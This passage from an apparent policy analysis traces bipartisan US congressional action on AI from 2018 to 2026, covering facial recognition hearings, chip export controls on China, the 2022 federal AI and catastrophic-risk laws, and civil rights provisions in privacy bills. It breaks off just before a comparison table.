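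Cummings had planned to call the FBI and GAO back within about two months, but the committee did not hold another hearing on the subject for seven months, and that hearing included neither. His death in October 2019 may have eased the committee's pressure on the FBI somewhat, but the plan for a bill continued. Maloney and Jordan renewed the promise three months after his death, and Meadows said he was as committed as he had been under Cummings.

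The timing fits Meadows's departure better, though timing is the only evidence for this explanation. He left Congress in March 2020 to become Trump's chief of staff. Jordan became the senior Republican on the Judiciary Committee that spring, and Comer succeeded him at House Oversight. The bill lost its two most vocal Republican supporters within months of Maloney's promise.

The pandemic reached Congress in the same month and surely slowed committee work. The House still passed the AI in Government Act that September, but that bill had already cleared House Oversight, whereas the facial recognition bill still needed a text that both sides could accept.

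The documented opposition from police and industry was mostly to bans. Parker told the committee that his association did not support moratoriums but did support "sensible safeguards" for transparency. Castro proposed requiring a warrant to track people's movements. Their objections help explain why Congress did not pass a moratorium, but they are a much weaker explanation for the lack of a disclosure bill.

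The hearings most strongly support the explanation that members split over scope. Maloney wanted to address harm to consumers as well as government use, and Jordan ruled out burdening companies before the witnesses had spoken. But this explains only why no broad law passed, because both leaders said they were working together on a narrower one. It seems that the dispute over companies made a broad law unlikely, and that the narrower one probably failed because it lost its sponsors during the pandemic.

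### Later bills and the airport

Senators had already introduced two narrow bipartisan bills. A 2019 bill by Roy Blunt, a Missouri Republican, and Schatz, the Democrat behind the AI in Government Act, would have required companies to get consent before using facial recognition on consumers. Another, by Chris Coons, a Delaware Democrat, and Mike Lee, a Utah Republican, would have required federal agents to get a warrant before using the technology to track a person in public for more than three days. Neither became law.

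The moratorium became a Democratic cause. In June 2020, during the protests over the police killing of George Floyd, Senators Ed Markey and Jeff Merkley and Representatives Pramila Jayapal and Ayanna Pressley introduced a bill to stop federal use of facial recognition until Congress authorized it. Neither that bill nor later versions had any Republican sponsors.

Airport face scans proved more promising for cooperation. At the June 2019 hearing, Austin Gould of the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) described a trial of face scans for international travelers in Atlanta. He confirmed to Ocasio-Cortez that passengers could decline, but had to opt out rather than opt in. Gould said the TSA's authority came from a 2001 law that requires it to identify passengers, but he knew of no money that Congress had specifically approved for the trial. Meadows, who sat on the Transportation Committee,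 replied that Congress had never envisioned this use and advised the agency to stop until it found its legal authority, according to the House Oversight Committee's transcript.

The TSA instead extended face scans to domestic checkpoints. In November 2023, Merkley and John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, introduced the Traveler Privacy Protection Act to restrict the scans. The following spring they tried to add limits to a must-pass aviation bill, but the Senate passed the bill without those limits. They introduced a new version of their own bill in 2025. The Senate Commerce Committee scheduled it for a markup that July, then took it off the agenda after the travel industry objected.

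An airport bill avoids most of the old dispute over private use because it restricts one federal agency and affects travelers of every political persuasion. Airlines and airports have a stake in shorter lines, so they may oppose even a limit on the government. The 2025 bill lapses with the 119th Congress in January 2027 unless it becomes law first.

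## National security, China and AI chips, 2018 to 2026

While House Oversight failed to produce a facial recognition bill, other committees got AI measures into law, usually through the NDAA, by arguing that the United States had to stay ahead of China. The early measures funded advice and research, but later ones restricted what American companies could sell, which was a harder test of bipartisan support.

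### A commission and a research program

Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence in the NDAA for fiscal 2019, which Trump signed in August 2018, a month before Hurd and Kelly published their white paper. The chairs and ranking members of six committees (armed services, commerce and intelligence in each chamber) each named one commissioner, so each party chose half of the congressional appointees. The secretaries of defense and commerce named the other three.

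Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, chaired the commission, and Robert Work, a former deputy secretary of defense, was vice chair. The other members included Safra Catz of Oracle, Andy Jassy of Amazon, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft and Andrew Moore of Google. Most of the rest came from research institutes or had worked in defense and intelligence. Nobody came from a civil rights group. Several commissioners worked for companies that sold computing services to the government or wanted to, so those companies had a commercial interest in the commission's advice. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a watchdog group, sued to open the commission's records and meetings, and a federal judge ruled in its favor.

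In their final report, in March 2021, the commissioners wrote that the country was not prepared to compete or defend itself in the age of AI. They urged Congress to:

- double non-defense spending on AI research every year until it reached $32 billion in 2026;
- pay for chip factories in the United States and keep the country at least two generations ahead of China in chipmaking;
- work with the Netherlands and Japan to keep the most advanced chipmaking machines out of China;
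- found a new agency for technology research and an academy to train digital staff for the government.

They opposed a global ban on autonomous weapons but wanted the government to affirm that only humans could order the use of nuclear weapons.

Congress often enacted smaller versions of the proposals, so it is hard to say how many it adopted. Instead of a new technology agency, for example, it added a technology directorate to the National Science Foundation. It never came close to providing $32 billion a year for research, and it did not create the academy. It came closest to adopting a proposal in full on chip factories, for which the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 provided $39 billion in incentives. Most Republicans voted against that law, although its supporters had presented it as a way to beat China. It passed the Senate 64–33 with 17 Republican votes and the House 243–187 with 24.

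The research program passed more easily. In March 2020 the two leaders of the House Science Committee, the Democrat Eddie Bernice Johnson and the Republican Frank Lucas, introduced the National AI Initiative Act. Portman and Schatz, who sponsored the AI in Government Act, had proposed a similar bill in the Senate in 2019 with Martin Heinrich, a New Mexico Democrat. Congress put Johnson and Lucas's bill into the NDAA for fiscal 2021.

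The act set up a White House office to coordinate agencies' AI research, a committee of outside advisers, and a task force to plan a shared pool of computing power and data for researchers. It also backed a network of AI research institutes and told NIST to write a voluntary framework for managing AI risks, which NIST published in January 2023. It authorized more than $6 billion over five years, though Congress has to provide the money in separate bills.

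Trump vetoed that NDAA on 23 December 2020 in a dispute unrelated to AI. He objected that it did not repeal a law that shields social media companies from lawsuits and that it would rename military bases that honored Confederates. Congress overrode the veto by 322–87 in the House and 81–13 in the Senate.

Like the AI in Government Act, the research program put no burden on any company. The most a member might have given up by voting for it was some future money.

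### From funding research to denying chips

The law that created the commission also contained the Export Control Reform Act, the legal basis for restricting sales of sensitive technology abroad. On 7 October 2022, almost eight weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT, the Commerce Department used the act to bar exports to China of the most advanced AI chips and much of the equipment for making them. The policy of denying China these chips therefore began in the executive branch.

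Congress took a larger role in January 2023, when the House voted 365–65 to create a Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party. All 65 opponents were Democrats, but 146 Democrats voted in favor. The committee can investigate and recommend but cannot report bills, so its members have to work through other committees. In 2024 it reported that five American venture capital firms had invested $1.9 billion in Chinese AI companies.

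Restricting investment in Chinese technology had broad support but took years to enact. In July 2023 the Senate voted 91–6 to add a notification requirement for some of these investments to the NDAA. The provision was dropped in negotiations with the House because Republicans disagreed over how to restrict investment and which committee would control the policy. Patrick McHenry, the Republican chair of the House Financial Services Committee, preferred sanctions on named companies.

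In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that came close to the best American ones, at what it said was a much lower cost. That April the select committee's chair, the Michigan Republican John Moolenaar, and its ranking member, the Illinois Democrat Raja Krishnamoorthi, published a joint report. They wrote that DeepSeek sent Americans' data to China, censored answers to suit the Communist Party, had probably copied the abilities of American models by training on their output, and ran on tens of thousands of Nvidia chips. The evidence for copying came partly from OpenAI, a competitor with an interest in the finding. Nvidia said it followed export rules.

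In February 2025 Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, and Darin LaHood, an Illinois Republican, proposed banning DeepSeek from government devices, as Congress had done with TikTok in 2022. In June, Moolenaar and Krishnamoorthi introduced the No Adversarial AI Act, which would bar federal agencies from using AI from China and other adversaries, with some exceptions. Its Senate sponsors were Rick Scott, a Florida Republican, and Peters, by then HSGAC's ranking member. These bills came closest to the oversight committees' usual work because they would limit only what the government could use.

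Congress enacted a narrower version in December 2025. *Latest NDAA Supports AI Safety, Innovation, and China Decoupling* (Kraus 2026) describes two bans in the NDAA for fiscal 2026. One keeps DeepSeek's app off the intelligence agencies' national security systems. The other applies to the Defense Department and covers all models from DeepSeek and from companies linked to its funder. Neither applies to civilian agencies.

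The same NDAA finally restricted American investment in Chinese AI and chips, and authorized $150 million a year for two years to run the program. It also ordered a steering committee of senior defense officials to plan for more advanced AI. Like the NDAA that carried the 2022 law on catastrophic risk, it let Congress pass AI measures that it seldom passed as separate bills. Kraus noted that the Trump administration's willingness to sell China powerful chips was one large exception to the separation between the two countries.

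### The chip bills

Most of the world's AI training runs on Nvidia chips. In 2025 and 2026 the dispute was mainly about two generations of them, the more powerful Blackwell and the H200, which was one generation older. In December 2025 Trump said he would let Nvidia sell H200s to approved customers in China, with the US government taking a quarter of the revenue.

The GAIN AI Act, from Senators Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, and Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, would have made chipmakers offer their products to American buyers before exporting them to China. Exporters would have had to certify, among other things, that they had no backlog of American orders, according to Mondaq. The Senate passed the measure in October 2025 as part of its NDAA. Nvidia lobbied against it, and negotiators left it out of the final law.

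Export controls belong to the House Foreign Affairs Committee and, in the Senate, to the Banking Committee. Foreign Affairs took up three bills in early 2026:

| Bill | What it would do | House Foreign Affairs Committee |
|---|---|---|
| AI OVERWATCH Act | Ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China and other "countries of concern" for a set period, and add conditions for weaker chips | 42–2, one voting present, 21 January |
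| Chip Security Act | Make chipmakers add security measures that detect smuggling, including checks on where chips are | 42–0, 26 March |
| MATCH Act | Restrict sales of essential chipmaking machines to China and push allies to do the same | Approved, 22 April |

The AI OVERWATCH Act came closest to challenging Trump. Its sponsor, the committee's Republican chair Brian Mast, told colleagues the matter was "not about kids playing Halo on their televisions" but about future warfare, Roll Call (2026) reported. According to Axios' *Bill to curb chip sales to China advances out of committee* (2026), the bill angered Trump's base, who thought it undermined his authority. Two Republicans, Rich McCormick and Andy Barr, voted against it. Darrell Issa, who had asked witnesses in 2018 whether the government could control AI exports as it does satellites, voted present.

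Mast had made concessions to win the other votes. The Trump administration supplied some of the bill's final text as "technical assistance." Democrats, including the ranking member, Gregory Meeks, supported the bill after the committee added a two-year ban on the most advanced chips, according to *Mast bill to expand chips oversight advances in House* (2026), from Rep. Sydney Kamlager-Dove's office. Meeks had introduced a bill in December to ban H200 sales as well, but the committee had not marked it up.

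So the bill banned outright only the chips that Trump was already withholding. It added conditions on sales of the H200, where he and the Democrats disagreed. Banks and Warren introduced the Senate version in April with two more senators from each party. According to FDD Action (2026), the advocacy arm of a think tank that favors tight controls, that version would require the Commerce Department to certify certain facts and give Congress 30 days' notice before licensing an H200 sale. Congress could use that time to object, but the president could veto any law that blocked a sale. The notice might still deter some sales by making them public.

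The Chip Security Act was easier to support because it targeted chip smuggling. Michigan Republican Bill Huizenga was its lead sponsor, and Ripon Advance's *GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga's Chip Security Act* lists Illinois Democrat Bill Foster among the original cosponsors. Asianet Newsable traces the bill partly to the select committee's findings on DeepSeek. A week before the markup, prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro with diverting Nvidia processors to Chinese buyers, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026). Bloomberg Government reported a voice vote at the markup, but Huizenga's office gave a tally of 42–0. Committees often hold a recorded vote after a voice vote, which may explain the difference.

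The select committee released another report in April, *Buy What It Can, Steal What It Must*, on how China obtains chips and chipmaking technology. The report recommended the MATCH Act, according to the committee's *Moolenaar Backs House Committee's Passage of Export Control Legislation*. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill a week later, along with bills to reward whistleblowers who report export violations and to deter the theft of American AI models. The MATCH Act revives the commissioners' 2021 proposal on chipmaking machines, with more pressure on allies.

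### Getting the bills into the defense bill

Supporters then turned to the NDAA for fiscal 2027. In June, FDD Action's *Request for Inclusion of AI Export Control Provisions in the FY2027 NDAA* (2026) asked the leaders of both parties in both chambers to include five export control measures. In July the three bills went into the manager's amendment, a package of changes to the Senate's version that the bill's managers assemble. According to *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), a press article that Banks's office republished, the technology industry strongly opposed all three and the administration had not publicly stated its position.

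The House committee had approved a two-year Blackwell ban, while the Senate package had an 18-month one. Banks presented the shorter ban as loyal to the president. In *Banks Secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026), his office wrote that the act "codifies President Trump's restrictions". Trump's supporters had complained of the opposite in January.

The Senate was slow to act for reasons that had little to do with chips. In July, Democrats voted against starting debate on the NDAA because they opposed the war with Iran and the bill's cost. By mid-October, the full House had passed its NDAA, but the Senate had only the Armed Services Committee's text (Cooper and Burke 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate*).

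News broke in November that Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, had had an undisclosed relationship with a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore-based Nvidia customer. Officials suspected the former executive of ties to Chinese intelligence. Lawmakers and advocates told Reuters that the scandal made chip legislation more likely (*Nvidia Spy Allegations Likely To Spur Laws To Tighten China's Access*, 2026).

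The Commerce Department moved first, announcing a rule on 16 November to restrict chip sales to data centers run by third parties abroad. The rule covers countries under US arms embargoes and requires licenses for five more, according to CyberScoop's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026). It was aimed at a gap in the chip bans, since a Chinese company that cannot import a chip may be able to rent time on one in another country.

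House lawmakers questioned Huang behind closed doors for more than 11 hours on 1 December. Two days later he testified in public before the Senate Banking Committee, where senators of both parties asked him about the possible diversion of chips to China and his relationship with Trump, according to PBS News' *3 takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026). The committee's Republican chair, Tim Scott of South Carolina, told him that "success does not immunize you from responsibility" and said of the two parties, "We are of one mind when it comes to US national security". Warren, the ranking member, accused Huang of lying to the public and to investors to justify sales to China, according to the transcript published by Hendrix (2026), *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*. Two other Republicans also criticized Nvidia's leadership: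 Katie Britt of Alabama suggested that Huang's mistakes came from arrogance, and Pete Ricketts of Nebraska wanted to subpoena the company's board.

Huang told Scott he believed people were smuggling computers containing Nvidia chips into China, but said Nvidia had complied with export controls. He also disclosed that Trump had called him twice while he was briefly out of the chief executive's job, according to Mollman and Feldman (2026) in *Jensen Huang hearing*.

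Scott endorsed the chip bills for the first time that day, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026) reported that House and Senate leaders had already agreed to include the three bills in the NDAA, so Scott's was the last approval the sponsors needed. The agreed ban would last at least 18 months. In early December the NDAA still had to pass both chambers, and Banks was urging senators to act quickly. He called the session with Huang the most bipartisan hearing he had ever been part of, according to IANS's *Republican Senator says US must pass chip export-control law now* (2026).

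### How far security unites the parties

The committee votes of 2026 are stronger evidence of bipartisan support than the earlier cases. The AI in Government Act cost little and left companies alone, and House Oversight's talks on facial recognition ran into trouble over private business. In 2026, Foreign Affairs voted 42 to 0 for new duties on some of the most valuable companies in the world. Security concerns seem able to persuade members of both parties to accept burdens on business, at least when the customer is China.

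Even so, the parties had different reasons to vote together. At the hearing, Scott asked who had endangered national security and when they knew. Warren also targeted the administration, wanting to know "why our government let him do that". In September, when Trump met the Chinese leader Xi Jinping, she had appeared with fellow Democrats Chuck Schumer and Andy Kim to press him on export controls, according to Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026). Democrats can use chip sales to criticize Trump, while Republicans have to choose between a president who wants some sales and voters who mostly do not. In a survey for the Ronald Reagan Institute, 57 percent of respondents supported strict limits on selling the most advanced AI chips to China and 36 percent opposed them.

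Republicans mostly resolved the conflict by writing a bill that they could describe as Trump's own policy. But the Republican-led Banking Committee also authorized a subpoena for Howard Lutnick, Trump's commerce secretary, in case he declined to appear on 17 December. Republican majorities rarely threaten to compel a cabinet member of their own party to testify. It is unclear whether Democrats would have supported the same limits on a Democratic president's power to license exports.

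The argument about China can also be used against regulation. R Street Institute's *AI Policy in Congress Mid-2025* (2025) contrasts a Senate Judiciary hearing of May 2023, where senators discussed licensing AI developers, with a Commerce hearing two years later called "Winning the AI Race". At the second, the Republican chair, Ted Cruz, wanted to remove restraints on the industry. Sam Altman of OpenAI, who had asked for regulation in 2023, now said that requiring approval before release would be "disastrous". R Street favors light regulation and so has reason to welcome this change, but the hearing titles and Altman's words support the contrast. Supporters of overriding state AI laws also argued that the United States could not risk falling behind.

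Members who accept the rivalry with China can therefore draw opposite conclusions about American developers. Scott told the hearing that losing the AI race was not an option. Minutes later Warren said that Congress needed "to rein in unlimited development of artificial intelligence" and that she would fight for it in the next Congress, when Democrats will hold the majority. She presented the ban on arming China's military as something Americans could support whatever they thought of AI regulation in general. That is probably why the chip bills won so many votes, and why those votes are weak evidence of what the same members would accept for AI systems sold at home.

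## The Senate's 2022 laws on federal AI and catastrophic risk

In the 117th Congress, HSGAC turned bipartisan agreement into law, which House Oversight had failed to do on facial recognition. Its chair, the Michigan Democrat Gary Peters, and its ranking member, the Ohio Republican Rob Portman, sponsored three measures that became law between October and December 2022. The AI Training Act concerns what federal staff know about AI, and the Advancing American AI Act concerns how agencies buy and track it. The Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act covers disasters that could set back civilization or end human life, including those AI might cause.

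OpenAI released ChatGPT during those months, but HSGAC had approved all three measures by early August, so the release did not influence the committee's support.

Peters and Portman had worked together since at least 2019, when they rewrote the AI in Government Act. Their committee positions helped as much as their shared interest, because a bill sponsored by both the chair and the ranking member is almost certain to get a markup and starts with a vote from each party.

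### Training staff and listing the government's AI

Peters and Portman introduced the AI Training Act in July 2021, and HSGAC approved it six days later. The final text, Congress's *Artificial Intelligence Training for the Acquisition Workforce Act* (2022), requires OMB to provide yearly training for civilian employees who manage programs, test systems, handle contracts, run logistics or estimate costs. The training must cover how AI works, how it could help the government, and its risks, including discrimination and threats to privacy. OMB must also measure how many people take part. The Defense Department is exempt, and the act expires after ten years.

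The bill passed the Senate by unanimous consent in December 2021. The House passed it under suspension of the rules on 29 September 2022, by 393–29, according to FastDemocracy's *AI Training Act*. Democrats never held more than 222 seats in that House, so at least 171 Republicans voted for it. This is the clearest evidence of cross-party support for any of the three measures, because neither of the others had its own recorded floor vote. ProPublica's history of the bill gives the date HSGAC approved it but no tally, so the committee stage is less informative.

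In HSGAC's press release, *Peters and Portman Bill to Help Improve Federal Workforce's Understanding*, the sponsors gave different reasons for the training. Portman wanted to know that "the AI we buy actually works", while Carolyn Maloney, who led the bill through the House, stressed privacy and civil liberties. The release also mentioned Chinese investment in AI and the National Security Commission on AI's call for this kind of training. In an earlier statement to Nextgov for *AI Workforce Training Bill Clears Senate* (2021), Peters had cited both competition with adversaries and Americans' freedoms.

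The Advancing American AI Act took longer to become law. Peters and Portman introduced it in April 2021, and HSGAC approved a revised version in May. LegiScan's *Advancing American AI Act* again lists no tally for the committee vote. The Senate never voted on the bill separately, but it became law as part of the NDAA for fiscal 2023, which President Biden signed on 23 December 2022. HSGAC had published its report on the bill four days earlier.

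The act's main requirement is that every agency keep an inventory of its uses of AI for five years and publish what it lawfully can. OMB also has to brief Congress every quarter on what agencies' AI contracts should cover, according to a Stanford HAI summary. Other provisions were meant to speed up the use of AI. BillTrack50, a bill-tracking service, lists a pilot program to deploy AI quickly across agencies and wider authority for the Department of Homeland Security to buy commercial products. The department also had to write policies on the risks of the AI it acquires. The act offered something to both agency heads who wanted more AI and civil liberties lawyers who wanted more scrutiny.

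Many agencies had not followed Trump's earlier order to list their uses of AI. The act put the requirement into law, and compliance slowly improved. FedScoop, which covers government technology, described the early inventories as full of inconsistencies and delays, with some errors. A combined list in 2023 had roughly 700 uses, and the 2024 edition had 2,133 from 41 agencies. The rise reflects both more use of AI and better counting, because the Biden administration had tightened the process. The second Trump administration kept the inventories, and OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2026) still cites the act as a legal basis for them.

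GAO's 2025 review of agencies' AI duties drew on five laws, all enacted between December 2020 and December 2022. Two were these Peters and Portman acts, and a third was the AI in Government Act, which the two senators had rewritten.

### Human extinction as a preparedness issue

Portman introduced the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act on 23 June 2022, with Peters as his cosponsor. The original Senate text, *Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022* (2022), defines existential risk as "the risk of human extinction" and global catastrophic risk as the risk of events that could "significantly harm, set back, or destroy human civilization at the global scale". Researchers who study such disasters commonly used these terms, but they were rare in legislation.

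The bill's examples of threats were nuclear war, severe pandemics, supervolcanoes, collisions with asteroids or comets, abrupt climate change, and deliberate or accidental dangers from "the use and development of emerging technologies". AI does not appear by name, but the sponsors' explanations place it on the list. HSGAC's report, *Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022* (2022), gave AI as its example of a technology that people might abuse with catastrophic results. The committee's press release, *Portman, Peters Bipartisan Bill to Ensure Federal Government is Prepared*, also warned of "AI systems gone awry", which suggests accidents as well as misuse. In the release, Portman spoke of "runaway uses of emerging technology like artificial intelligence".

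Most of the bill concerned what the government would do before and after a disaster, whatever had caused it. The president would:

- set up a committee of senior officials from across the government to assess the risks over the next 30 years;
- report on whether plans for continuity of government, which are meant to keep essential functions running in an emergency, would survive a global catastrophe;
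- write a strategy for providing food, water, shelter and public safety, on the assumption that infrastructure had failed, states could not cope and the military was busy elsewhere;
- have the Department of Homeland Security test the plans in a national exercise.

HSGAC considered the bill on 3 August 2022. Portman and Alex Padilla, a California Democrat, offered a replacement text, and the committee approved it by voice vote. The committee's report lists six Democrats (Peters, Hassan, Sinema, Rosen, Padilla and Ossoff) and four Republicans (Lankford, Romney, Scott and Hawley) as present. The list omits Portman, although he offered the amendment, and Rand Paul, who later succeeded him as ranking member. John Cornyn, a Texas Republican, and Hassan, a New Hampshire Democrat, became cosponsors three days later.

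The bill dealt with the end of humanity but provoked no argument, probably because of how its supporters framed it. In mid-2022 the pandemic was a recent example of an unlikely disaster for which the government had prepared badly, and Portman began his case with it. *A Step Forward in Mitigating Existential Threats*, by the Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, did the same. It compared the $16 trillion that COVID-19 had cost the country with the $65 billion that the White House estimated would help prevent the next pandemic. The group's concern about AI was also partly about disease, since software that finds cures for resistant bacteria could help a terrorist find strains that evade those cures.

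Because the bill covered every cause, a senator who thought AI risk was far-fetched could support it to address pandemics or nuclear war. It treated climate change, which usually divides the parties, only as a possible emergency and did not mention emissions. Each party could also recognize its own language in the strategy, which called for both federal relief for civilians and "personal and local readiness and non-reliance on government relief".

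This framing was a drawback for people mainly worried about AI, because stockpiles and backup command posts help after infrastructure fails but do little to stop a company from building a dangerous system. The bill would have had experts estimate that danger, but it would not have given anyone the power to reduce it.

### What changed before enactment

The separate bill reached the Senate calendar on 13 December, according to LegiScan's *Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022*, and went no further. Congress enacted a shorter version on 23 December in the same NDAA as the Advancing American AI Act. The table compares the introduced text, the Senate committee's replacement and the law as it now stands in the U.S. Code. FEMA is the Federal Emergency Management Agency, part of the Department of Homeland Security.

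| | Introduced, June 2022 | Approved by HSGAC, August 2022 | Enacted, December 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In charge | President, with a new interagency committee | President, with a new interagency committee | Secretary of Homeland Security and head of FEMA, with no new committee |
| Global catastrophic risk | Could "harm, set back, or destroy" civilization | Could "harm, set back, or destroy" civilization | Could "harm or set back" civilization |
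| Risk assessment | Once, within a year | Within a year, then every ten years | Within a year, then every ten years |
| Review of intelligence and early warning | Yes | Yes | No |
| Report on continuity of government | Yes, with a budget proposal | Yes, with a budget proposal | No |
| Plan to protect civilians | Separate strategy, within a year | Addition to existing emergency plans, no deadline | Addition to existing emergency plans, no deadline |
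| National exercise | Within a year of the implementation plan | Within a year of the addition | Within a year of the addition |

The definition of existential risk still includes human extinction, and the assessment still has to cover it. The list of example threats is also unchanged. But after HSGAC's vote, Congress cut most of the work the bill would have given the White House, including the continuity report, which the committee had presented as a main purpose of the bill. Congress also added a rule that the act gives the secretary no new authority except to coordinate and facilitate the required assessments and reports. It is unclear who asked for these cuts, or whether they objected to the substance or just to the amount of work.

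The lack of a deadline for the secretary's addition to the emergency plans weakened the plan to protect civilians. FEMA has to run the exercise within a year of that addition, so if the secretary never makes it, FEMA never has to run the exercise.

### The assessment and after

The first report to Congress was due by 23 December 2023. Homeland Security's science directorate and FEMA assigned the analysis to the Homeland Security Operational Analysis Center, which the nonprofit RAND runs for the department. Willis, Narayanan and colleagues (2024) wrote the analysis, which RAND publicized in a newsletter on 31 October 2024, about ten months after the deadline.

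They studied six threats. Five came from the list in the act, and they chose AI for the sixth, emerging technologies. According to the newsletter, they found that overall global catastrophic risk had risen in recent years and would probably rise further in the next decade, while the risk from asteroids, comets and supervolcanoes should stay the same.

Much of the chapter on AI is about how it could worsen other dangers. Policy Commons, a library of policy documents, lists sections on nuclear war, pandemics, environmental damage, and the disruption of government, the economy and infrastructure. The chapter also has a part on "global human disempowerment", in which people would lose control over their own future. This is much closer to the concerns of frontier AI researchers than anything in the act. Willis and colleagues also discuss the uncertain timing of these risks, why errors in AI systems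 can be hard to detect and correct, and how people could manage the danger.

The bill never named AI, but it led to a government-funded study with a full chapter on it. The next assessment is not due until December 2033. That interval is very long for AI, though reasonable for risks such as supervolcanoes.

There is little sign of the later steps. Legis1, a service that follows Congress, reported that a national preparedness exercise began in April 2026, but it does not connect the exercise with the 2022 act, and Congress has required such exercises for decades. FEMA's future has also been uncertain since January 2025, when Trump called for dissolving the agency in its current form, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The FEMA Act of 2025* (2026). On the scale of support, the act reached enactment, but only the assessment is confirmed to have been carried out.

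### Agreement about the danger or about a study

One could take the act as proof that addressing catastrophic risk already had bipartisan support before ChatGPT. Its lead sponsor was a Republican, and Cornyn, a conservative who did not sit on the committee, joined him. The sponsors raised AI themselves when few voters were asking about it, and Congress put a definition of human extinction into federal law.

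A less flattering explanation is that members accepted the bill because it only required a study. HSGAC found that it would have "no regulatory impact" and impose no mandates on the private sector, so no industry had a reason to lobby against it. Congress also removed some of the bill's duties before enacting it, which made it even easier to accept than the version the committee had approved.

I think the second explanation accounts better for why the bill passed. Only four senators, two from each party, put their names to it. The rest just didn't object, either in a voice vote or when they voted for a defense bill thousands of pages long. But even an easy bill needs someone to care about it, and most easy bills die anyway. That the bill was easy to support doesn't explain why the leaders of both parties on HSGAC spent time on human extinction. Their interest seems to have been real, but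 we can infer little from it about the other 96 senators.

The coalition also depended on two senators, Gary Peters and Rob Portman. Portman retired in January 2023. Peters found another Republican partner, Thom Tillis of North Carolina, for a later Senate bill, but that bill dealt with how agencies buy AI.

Accepting a study also did not commit anyone to rules for developers. Josh Hawley, who was present when HSGAC approved the bill, later proposed such rules with a Democrat. Transformer reported that another Republican, Ted Cruz, dismissed AI's existential dangers as "all theoretical" at a Commerce Committee markup in 2024 and said that legislation should be "incremental and targeted".

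## Civil rights provisions in privacy and AI bills, 2022 to 2024

Under the laws that Peters and Portman passed in 2022, discrimination was a risk that federal staff should learn about. That summer the House Energy and Commerce Committee went much further and approved a privacy bill that would have banned companies from using personal data to discriminate. Nearly every committee member of both parties voted for it. Two years later the committee's leaders deleted the ban from their next privacy bill. A month later, the Senate Commerce Committee approved an AI bill that would have stopped federal agencies from even recommending that developers check their systems for unequal effects.

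Most of the argument concerns disparate impact. Tech Policy Press' *Congress Is About to Hand Corporate America a License to Discriminate* explains that a worker can bring a discrimination claim in two ways. In a disparate treatment claim, courts look for evidence of intent, such as a supervisor's remarks about not wanting to work with women. In a disparate impact claim, the worker shows that a policy disproportionately harms one group, whether or not anyone meant it to. Software has no intent for a court to find, but a lender's model that isn't given applicants' race could still reject more Black applicants because it relies on ZIP codes. Brookings' *The legal doctrine that will be key to preventing AI discrimination* therefore argues that liability for disparate impact should be lawmakers' top priority.

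### The clause that passed 53 to 2

In June 2022 three members of Congress released a draft of the American Data Privacy and Protection Act, which would have set national rules for what companies may do with personal data. They were Frank Pallone, the New Jersey Democrat who chaired the House Energy and Commerce Committee, Cathy McMorris Rodgers of Washington, the committee's top Republican, and Senator Roger Wicker, a Mississippi Republican. Access Now, a digital rights group, welcomed the draft for bringing civil rights protections "into the digital age".

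Section 207 of the American Data Privacy and Protection Act would have barred companies and nonprofits from using personal data to discriminate when they offer goods or services, or in a way that "otherwise makes unavailable" equal access to them, because of a person's sex, race, color, religion, national origin or disability. They could still have used such data to test themselves for bias or to diversify a pool of applicants or customers. The House Energy and Commerce Committee's report on the bill, *American Data Privacy and Protection Act* (2022), gives the full text.

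Section 207 also covered the algorithms themselves:

- Large data holders, meaning companies with at least $250 million in yearly revenue and data on more than five million people, had to assess any algorithm that posed a "consequential risk of harm". They had to do so every year and describe the algorithm's design, training data and outputs.
- The assessment had to explain what the company was doing about possible harms to minors, about access to housing, education, jobs, health care, insurance and credit, and about disparate impact.
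- Developers of algorithms for consequential decisions had to evaluate the design and training data before release.
- Companies had to send both documents to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law. They could redact trade secrets and did not have to publish anything.

The clause exempted governments and contractors working for them, so it would not have covered the police searches that House Oversight had examined in 2019. It also excluded information that employers collect from job applicants.

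The committee wrote that developers need to test algorithms to prevent unintentional discrimination, and cited reporting that minority borrowers paid more for home loans. It also listed political party registration, along with race and sex, among the grounds on which an algorithm might have a disparate impact. Including party registration probably appealed to Republicans who suspected technology companies of bias against conservatives.

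On 20 July 2022 the committee approved the bill, including section 207, by 53 votes to 2, with no Republicans opposed. The two opponents, Anna Eshoo and Nanette Barragán, were California Democrats who worried that the bill would override their state's stronger privacy law. Eshoo's amendment to let states pass stronger laws lost by 8 to 48.

Republicans did not necessarily like section 207, the bill's civil rights section, and may have accepted it as one concession in exchange for preemption, the overriding of state laws. The Congressional Research Service's *Overview of the American Data Privacy and Protection Act, H.R. 8152* (2022) notes that the bill offered new compromises on preemption and private lawsuits, the two issues that had blocked earlier attempts. Both had already come up in House Oversight's facial recognition hearings. Business groups and most Republicans wanted one national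 standard, while most Democrats wanted people to be able to sue.

They had reason to know that it covered AI. In October 2022, before ChatGPT's release, the law firm Mayer Brown (2022) was describing section 207 to clients as oversight of AI and algorithmic decisions. The House never voted on the bill. Speaker Nancy Pelosi objected to overriding California's law, and the bill lapsed in January 2023.

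### How the clause left the privacy bill

McMorris Rodgers, a Republican, became chair when her party took the House. In April 2024, sixteen months after the release of ChatGPT, she and Maria Cantwell, the Washington Democrat who chaired Senate Commerce, released the first draft of a successor bill. The draft, U.S. Congress' *American Privacy Rights Act of 2024* (2024), still had a section called "Civil rights and algorithms".

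A subcommittee approved a draft in May. A new version without the civil rights section appeared on 20 June, a week before the full committee's markup. The table compares the three texts.

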